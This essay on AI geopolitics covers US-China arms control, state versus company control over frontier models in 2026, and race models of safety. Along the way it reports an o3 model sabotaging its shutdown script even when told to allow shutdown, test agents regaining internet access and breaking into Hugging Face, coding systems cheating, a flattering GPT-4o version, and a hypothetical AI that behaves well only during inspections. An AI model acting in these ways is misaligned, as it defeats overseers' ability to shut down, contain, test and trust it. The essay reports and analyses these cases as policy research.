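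Others hoped to start with talks. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping visited the White House in September to discuss AI among other topics. Before the visit, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that the two governments agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and share research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wanted them to use their dialogue to prepare verification measures. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicted that one or two years of negotiation would produce several loosely connected arrangements instead of a single treaty. It pointed out that China had no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks, so American experts might not know whom to talk to.

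Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control. They argue that China would sign a treaty and cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. They think China favours limits because it is behind, and would use them to slow the United States while it caught up. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping its promises. In their view, AI depends on computing power, factories, talent and energy, and isn't a weapon that anyone can count and cap. They conclude that Washington should use its control of key inputs to deny advanced AI to China, without asking for China's cooperation.

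Dodge and Hochberg make a strong point, which Daley accepts, that a country expecting a lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring. But their history is selective. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with inspectors watching. Dodge and Hochberg could respond, correctly, that the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Taken together, this history suggests that a treaty can be worth having for some years even if it eventually fails.

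Denying chips to China also requires much of the information that a treaty would, such as where the chips are, including those already sold. Dodge and Hochberg admit that some chips get past the controls. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Unlike a treaty, export controls don't need Beijing's consent, but if officials can't track chips well enough to verify a treaty, they will also struggle to enforce a ban.

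Dodge and Hochberg also take seriously the possibility that AI will disobey. They describe a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that any arms control framework must treat AI models as "potentially exercising agency". They disclose at the end of the article that Claude largely wrote this part, which also contains the argument that verification is almost impossible. They reject arms control and recommend that the United States go "as quickly as possible". That might keep it ahead of China, but they don't explain how it would keep American models under American control.

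## Whether states or companies control advanced AI

Dodge and Hochberg want to keep advanced AI under American control, which could mean control by the government or by a few companies, most of them in California. State-centrism implies that it makes little difference which of them has control, because a government can overrule any company on its territory.

### Companies as geopolitical actors

In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, argued that the companies building AI are geopolitical actors in their own right. These companies run the systems and understand them better than officials do, so Bremmer and Suleyman wanted them at the table when governments write the rules. (Suleyman was running an AI company at the time and would have had a seat.)

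Waltz had answered a similar argument about multinational corporations in 1979. He wrote that governments may leave companies alone for long periods, but "when the crunch comes, states remake the rules by which other actors operate". On this view, companies hold power only while governments allow it.

That reply is hard to refute because we can describe anything a company does as something a government hasn't forbidden yet. It is easier to test if we ask what a government would lose by stepping in and whether officials would know when to do it. Breaking control into parts also helps, because different parties may own the computers, hold the model weights, decide on release, learn of incidents first, and have the power to compel the others.

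### Computers and weights

Companies own most of the machines that train AI, unlike the Manhattan Project's factories, which the US government owned. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that companies' share of the computing power in such machines rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, though its data covered at most a fifth of the world's total. The leading American laboratories also keep their best models' weights to themselves and sell access, so an official who wants to use Claude has to get it from Anthropic or one of its partners.

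Governments put up with this because they need the expertise, according to Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*. A state that controls its experts tightly gets less out of them, and one that leaves them alone may find them building the wrong things or selling to rivals. Johansen and Kruck therefore expect governments to keep changing their methods, which they sort into four:

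| | The state gives orders | The state offers inducements |
|---|---|---|
| **Using its own capacities** | Centralised capacity-building: the state does the work itself | Collaborative capacity-building: the state and companies pool their staff and skills |
| **Using rules** | Hard regulation: binding duties and sanctions | Soft regulation: voluntary guidelines |

They developed the theory from the history of American autonomous weapons and expect one method to dominate at a time, with some overlap. In June 2026 the US government was using three of these methods on Anthropic. It had just announced a voluntary scheme for early access to new models. The Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency (NSA) on offensive cyber operations. The government then issued an order.

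### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's response to a US government recall is a very strong example for realists, who hold that states control advanced AI. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the reasons for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but Anthropic obeyed the same day. It also agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is fair, transparent and set out in law.

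According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, so officials were relying on one company for information about another. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which rival models could also find. Anthropic had good reason to play the problem down, but the letter contained no details to compare with its account.

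The legal basis was also new. Commerce often sends private letters of this kind to stop chip exports to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but it had never used one so broadly. Commerce counted using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

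Two weeks after the order, Commerce let about 100 approved American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises. The government mostly gained information and cooperation that it could not have produced by itself.

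Saying that "the state" acted is also an exaggeration. The official in charge of export controls told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. Waltz's theory can leave out the government's internal workings, much as an economist can leave out a firm's committees, but anyone trying to predict the next order has to know which department's officials have a grievance.

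European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology their countries relied on. Most governments depend on foreigners for advanced AI, whether Washington or the companies have more control over it. This dependence is consistent with Waltz's theory of international politics.

### A voluntary scheme

The president's order of 2 June ruled out compulsory licences, but the government has since obtained much the same thing by asking for it. Just Security argued that the president couldn't lawfully have created such licences without a statute, and that courts would have stopped him.

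On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news", and OpenAI had to wait for the administration's approval in July to release the model broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company could treat such a request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that rarely agrees with the Center, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise".

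The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. Axios then reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA examined unreleased ones more closely than the public knew. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened this to a secret regulatory regime.

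If that is right, the US government has more control over model releases than its published rules give it. How much more is unclear, because a company that complies with a request may have feared punishment, agreed with the officials, or wanted their goodwill. The best evidence would be a case in which a company refused a request and released its model anyway, but no such case is publicly known.

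### Terms of military use

Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the Pentagon responded in February 2026 by naming the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and by April the two sides were fighting in two federal courts. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

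A government evidently finds it easier to stop a company from doing something than to make it supply a product on terms the company dislikes. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic and buy from a competitor, which limits the power of any one laboratory as long as the others are willing to sell. But the government still needed Anthropic after punishing it. Claude was reportedly suggesting targets in Iran when the air campaign began on 28 February, and the reports about engineers at the NSA came in June.

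*Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) describes an "AI Empire" in which technology giants and militaries jointly produce new forms of sovereignty. Its authors would say that asking which side has control misses how much power the two create together. The engineers at the NSA fit that description well, but the court cases don't, because the partners in them have different ideas about what the technology is for.

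The quarrel also makes the June order harder to interpret. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials weren't seriously worried about the models and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. If so, the order is still good evidence that a state can command a company, but poor evidence that the state can recognise a dangerous model.

### Who finds out first

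Companies are usually the first to learn of an incident, if anyone learns of it at all. OpenAI publicly disclosed who had broken into Hugging Face, and the Australian government learned about the Medicare breach about three months late. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting and powers to investigate serious incidents.

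The reports worked better when they concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They told the government, and VandeHei reports that the discussions stayed secret for months. Google reported similar but lesser progress. None of the companies had broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

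The administration asked the two laboratories to pause the research, and the request became public in early December 2026. On 5 December they replied in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were making it harder to get help with new attacks from their models. They did not announce a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

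*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, reported on 7 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused work. The next day the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). The companies may have privately stopped some projects while defending their right to pursue them, but outsiders can't check this.

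The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) describes companies and independent experts insisting that such controls would harm national security. The agency may already have known about the weaknesses, since it keeps such discoveries secret. But it would still have needed the companies to tell it that their models could find them, and it would have little reason to require a first look if it already had one.

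### A delay nobody ordered

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said the company would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, though no government had demanded a delay. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

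This supports Bremmer and Suleyman, because a company made a decision of international importance by itself. It also shows how little one company can do. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A government could impose a much longer delay on every laboratory in its territory, whereas a laboratory cannot impose one on its rivals.

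Anthropic wanted the delay partly because of what its next model might do, whereas officials in the disputes over exports, early access and cryptography were mainly worried about who might use a model or a discovery.

### Beijing and its companies

China's leading models also come from companies, but the state has more ways to direct them. Since 2023, many generative AI services offered to the Chinese public have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had also told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

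A Chinese company can read its government's general rules for releasing a chatbot, while the American public can't read the framework for frontier models. But the Chinese rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they wouldn't cover an internal test like the one OpenAI was running in July, although other Chinese laws would punish the break-in afterwards.

The lack of public quarrels does not prove that the Chinese state has perfect control over its AI companies. A Chinese laboratory that objected to military use of its models probably wouldn't sue the armed forces, and its objections might never reach a newspaper. Johansen and Kruck's theory was meant for democracies, but Beijing shares some of the problem they describe because it wants its companies to be inventive as well as obedient.

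American companies have organised their own defence against Chinese ones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three rivals share information to detect competitors that copy their models by training on the outputs. Such copying can reveal some of what a model's weights contain even when the weights themselves stay secret. The companies' information sharing resembles the cartel that Vaynman and Volpe proposed, but it is smaller and private.

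### Weights that anyone can download

The June order worked because Fable 5 ran only where Anthropic allowed it. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would not have stopped existing copies from running.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control too. Anthropic kept Fable users' data for 30 days so that it could spot people who bypassed the safeguards and cut them off. Once a model runs on strangers' computers, the company can't see what they ask or repair the model's filters, and can only decide whether to publish the next model.

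Governments can act before a model's weights are published, or at a few points afterwards. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. It isn't settled whether weights count as constitutionally protected speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless. Since the best downloadable models are Chinese, an American ban on publishing weights would miss most of them.

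Some control remains because a large model still needs a lot of chips, so cloud companies can refuse customers and police can trace servers. But this is ordinary law enforcement against many users, and it gets harder as good models become small enough to run on cheap machines. In this case, neither the states Waltz emphasizes nor the companies Bremmer and Suleyman emphasize have much control over the model itself.

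### Commanding a company and controlling a model

State-centrism is fairly accurate for models that stay on company servers. The American and Chinese governments can stop a company when they choose to, and no company has shown that it can prevent this. The governments are much less able to learn what the companies know or to get a company's help on terms it rejects.

None of this shows that the tool framing is correct. Suppose that on 9 July 2026 the Commerce Department had ordered OpenAI to keep its test models off other companies' networks. OpenAI would surely have agreed, since it thought its test environment already kept them off. But its agents had regained internet access the day before, and its security staff would not notice for another ten days. The intrusion would have gone ahead even though the state had complete authority over the company.

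Switching a model off is easier than carrying out most government orders, because it doesn't require the model's cooperation as long as the company holds every copy. A laboratory could obey a ban on cryptography research by cancelling its projects, for example, but an agent working on another mathematical problem might still come across a cryptographic weakness that those projects could have found.

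The mistake is just as easy to make in the other direction. If Bremmer and Suleyman turned out to be right and governments lost all influence over the laboratories, AI systems could still be tools, owned by companies and doing exactly what the laboratories wanted.

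## Whether treating AI as a race makes AI systems more dangerous

Any company or government that controls an advanced AI project will have rivals, and people who fear a rival often accept dangers they would otherwise avoid. Theories about states can therefore explain why sensible people might build an AI system they don't trust, which is their most useful contribution for anyone worried about AI systems themselves.

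### Security dilemmas and arms races

In 1903, a British army memorandum considered building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off. The memorandum favoured building. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that the memorandum never mentions the possibility that neither side would build one.

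This is a security dilemma, because what one country builds for its own protection looks like a threat to the other. Jervis thinks such dilemmas are worst when a state would suffer badly if it held back and its rival didn't. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while supporters thought catastrophe would then be "all but certain". People who disagree about racing China to superintelligence often disagree about how bad it would be if China got there first.

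"Arms race" has a narrower meaning than "race". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre uses a 1979 definition, under which two or more comparable states increase their military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent and can reach 25 per cent.

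By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Even doubling that in a year would have raised total defence spending by less than 1 per cent, so Scharre concluded there was no AI arms race. In a later podcast with Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition". Private companies spend far more on AI, but mostly not on weapons.

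Competition can be dangerous without being an arms race, though. Scharre worries that armed forces will field AI systems before testing them properly because they expect their rivals to do the same. His example is the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Under pressure to keep to a schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case shows that haste can be dangerous, not that foreign rivals cause it.

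### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses the worry about rivals as a simple mathematical model. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

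Suppose one team has a capability of 0.6 and the other 0.5. If both are completely safe, the stronger team wins and nothing goes wrong. But the weaker team can win by cutting its safety to 0.85, at a 15 per cent risk of disaster. The stronger team can then retake the lead with a small cut of its own, and so on:

| | Stronger team's score | Weaker team's score | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
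| Both completely safe | **−0.40** | −0.50 | 0% |
| Weaker team cuts safety to 0.85 | −0.40 | **−0.35** | 15% |
| Stronger team cuts safety to 0.94 | **−0.34** | −0.35 | 6% |
| Weaker team cuts safety to 0.83 | −0.34 | **−0.33** | 17% |

How far this goes depends on the model's enmity parameter, *e*. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the stronger team's safety is *s*, the weaker team must set its own safety just below *s* − 0.1 to overtake it. Doing so has an expected value of about *s* − 0.1, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* for accepting defeat, so the weaker team keeps cutting until *s* falls to 0.1/*e*.

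If each team considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, *e* is 1 and the stronger team ends up with a safety of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent risk. If *e* is 0.5, the risk is 80 per cent, and if *e* is 0.1 or less, neither team cuts any precautions. The extra risk doesn't change which team wins, because the stronger team would also win if both took every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that skimping on precautions makes a disaster more likely, so these percentages aren't forecasts. Their model does show that two teams can create the danger even when both fully understand it.

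### When safer technology increases the risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that making a risky technology safer can backfire. In their model, two states learn more about the technology over time, and each decides whether to use a powerful but risky version, use a weaker but safer one, or wait.

A government might settle for a weaker version of an AI system, with a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, because the powerful version has a 20 per cent chance. If researchers then halved the powerful version's risk, the government might decide to use it, and the actual risk would rise from 2 to 10 per cent. Further research that got the risk below 2 per cent would leave everyone safer. If the government were hostile enough to its rival to use the powerful version even at 20 per cent, the first improvement would already have reduced the actual risk. So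 safety research is most likely to increase the risk when rivals are not very hostile.

The model also suggests that competitors slightly behind the leader are the ones to worry about. *Safety Not Guaranteed* compares competitors to runners near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and one level with the leader can win fairly, but one slightly behind may cheat. A behavioural experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), partly supports this. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponents' latest moves. However, they were playing a game in which nobody's actual safety was at stake.

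*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a disaster, however large, need not stop laboratories from racing. Suppose a laboratory is certain that its rival will go ahead, and that the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever gets there first. The laboratory then faces the same risk whether it races or waits, so its decision depends only on the prize and not on the size of the catastrophe.

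That reasoning fails if waiting might persuade the rival to wait too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances steadily. When the firms are level, both pause unless they are too far ahead of what safety research can handle, in which case they race. Racing at that point makes some sense, because in the model each further advance adds less danger than the one before, and safety research would take longer to catch up. If the model is right, agreeing to slow down is easier early on, though the danger is less obvious then.

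### Would a faster race be safer?

Two chapters in the volume by the political scientist Sarah Kreps and colleagues differ on how quickly to reach AGI. Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments can't tell how close their rivals are and may assume the worst. She points to the early nuclear age, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI quickly, with enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress, might therefore be safer than taking longer. Once it arrives, AGI could help leaders foresee how a blockade or sanctions might escalate.

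Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the problem, because companies in a hurry skip precautions. He includes loss of control among the crises this could cause.

Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then fits his timetable much better than hers. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so there is less reason to shorten it further.

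Her case for openness is harder to judge. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about capabilities can increase the danger, because teams that discover they are close compete harder. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities between 0 and 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
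| Capabilities between 0 and 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both cases, but laboratories can hardly avoid knowing what their own models can do. The last two columns are therefore more relevant, and in them openness reduces the danger in the first case but increases it in the second. Kreps could also reply that she is worried about governments misreading each other and starting a war, a risk the model leaves out.

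Openness might also make restraint easier to maintain. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model to keep pacing themselves. In Gan's model, if laboratories published all their findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. That is far more openness than Kreps proposes. Gan also warns that real laboratories publish late and keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

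### Race language and regulation

Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that race language defeats regulation by making every safeguard look like help for the enemy. Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that a lead in AI will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

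He has good evidence against a lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI had shown that such models worked. They acknowledge that self-improving AI could produce a more lasting lead but doubt that it would, though AI already does a growing share of AI research.

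Abiri is less convincing on regulation and speed. Much of the research he relies on is about environmental rules, which sometimes encouraged companies to invent cleaner products. A rule that requires three more months of testing will delay a model, and the better defence of such a rule is that the delay is useful if researchers need that time to find the model's faults.

Arguments based on an AI race have not always succeeded, either. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was necessary to beat China, but it never became law. China dropped a proposed system of blanket licensing from its 2023 rules for generative AI, apparently to help the industry, but kept security assessments.

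Arbel and Tokson also think the language can create the race it describes. One country's investment alarms the other, whose response then seems to prove that the first was right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American sprint meant to beat China could provoke it into racing. Officials who talk only about winning may also repeat the oversight in the 1903 memorandum and fail to consider that neither side has to build the thing.

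### Whether rivalry has changed safety decisions

The clearest evidence comes from AI companies' own policies. Brundage points out that by May 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. These policies show that the companies expected rivalry to affect safety, but they don't show that any company has relaxed its safeguards for this reason.

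Brundage also found that outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain some of this change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be releasing models with fewer known or easily discovered faults. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and customers reported that widely available coding systems cheated on their tasks.

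In government, the most direct example is an order by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, to integrate AI into various military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth acknowledged the danger from AI systems and accepted it because of a race. It is unclear from the quotation whether anyone then skipped a particular test.

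It is also unclear whether competition contributed to the incidents of 2026. OpenAI may have resumed testing before the Hugging Face intrusion because it was in a hurry, or because its staff had misunderstood the earlier breakdown. Internal messages about the decision to resume would help settle this, but OpenAI has not published them.

Competitors can still slow down, at least briefly, while their rivals keep working. OpenAI and Anthropic paused part of their training after the incidents. Anthropic later delayed its next large training run, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. The US government also delayed several models, mainly because it feared misuse.

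Gan's model suggests that these pauses may achieve little, because when a single laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common rule that slows all three extends this period to 69 months and reduces the probability to about 4 per cent. Making every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, only reduces it to about 54 per cent.

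In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and it includes no penalties. Gan expects audits to reduce some risks but not to slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster.

Much of this evidence concerns companies competing with one another, often within California. If a company shortens its tests to release a model before an American rival does, a treaty with China would not remove that pressure, but a U.S. rule that applied to both companies might.

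### Where the danger comes from

State-centred theory still explains how people who don't want a disaster can each have a reason to risk one, and it suggests what would weaken that reason. Jervis's point about states that can survive being cheated is especially useful. If James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that came second in an AI race, that country can safely be much more cautious than its leaders might suppose.

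International relations scholars can also add loss of control to their theories without abandoning their focus on states. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race carries the familiar risks of losing to a rival and starting a war, as well as a new risk that humanity loses control of AI. They observe that scholars have focused overwhelmingly on narrow AI, which hides this new risk. A state with a decisive lead might end international anarchy by dominating everyone else, but if its superintelligence escaped human control, the AI could dominate that state too.

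None of this explains why an AI system would be dangerous. Gan takes the 75 per cent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and uses it as an assumption, not an estimate. The benefit of slowing down depends on another assumption, that researchers learn how to make AI safer in the extra time. If they don't, a slower race can increase the risk in Gan's model, because people live with dangerous systems for longer. Finding out whether researchers are learning fast enough requires studying AI, not just rivalry.

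The model by Armstrong and colleagues also assumes that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. But in 2026, several organisations lost track of what their agents were doing during tests, before anyone had won the race.

The models also assume that a team can choose and measure its level of safety. An AI system that can tell when it is being tested could make this impossible. Suppose two rivals agree to keep safety at 0.85 and both pass every inspection, but their AI systems behave well only during inspections and true safety is only 0.5. Neither side has cheated, yet the risk of disaster is 50 per cent instead of the 15 per cent they agreed to accept.
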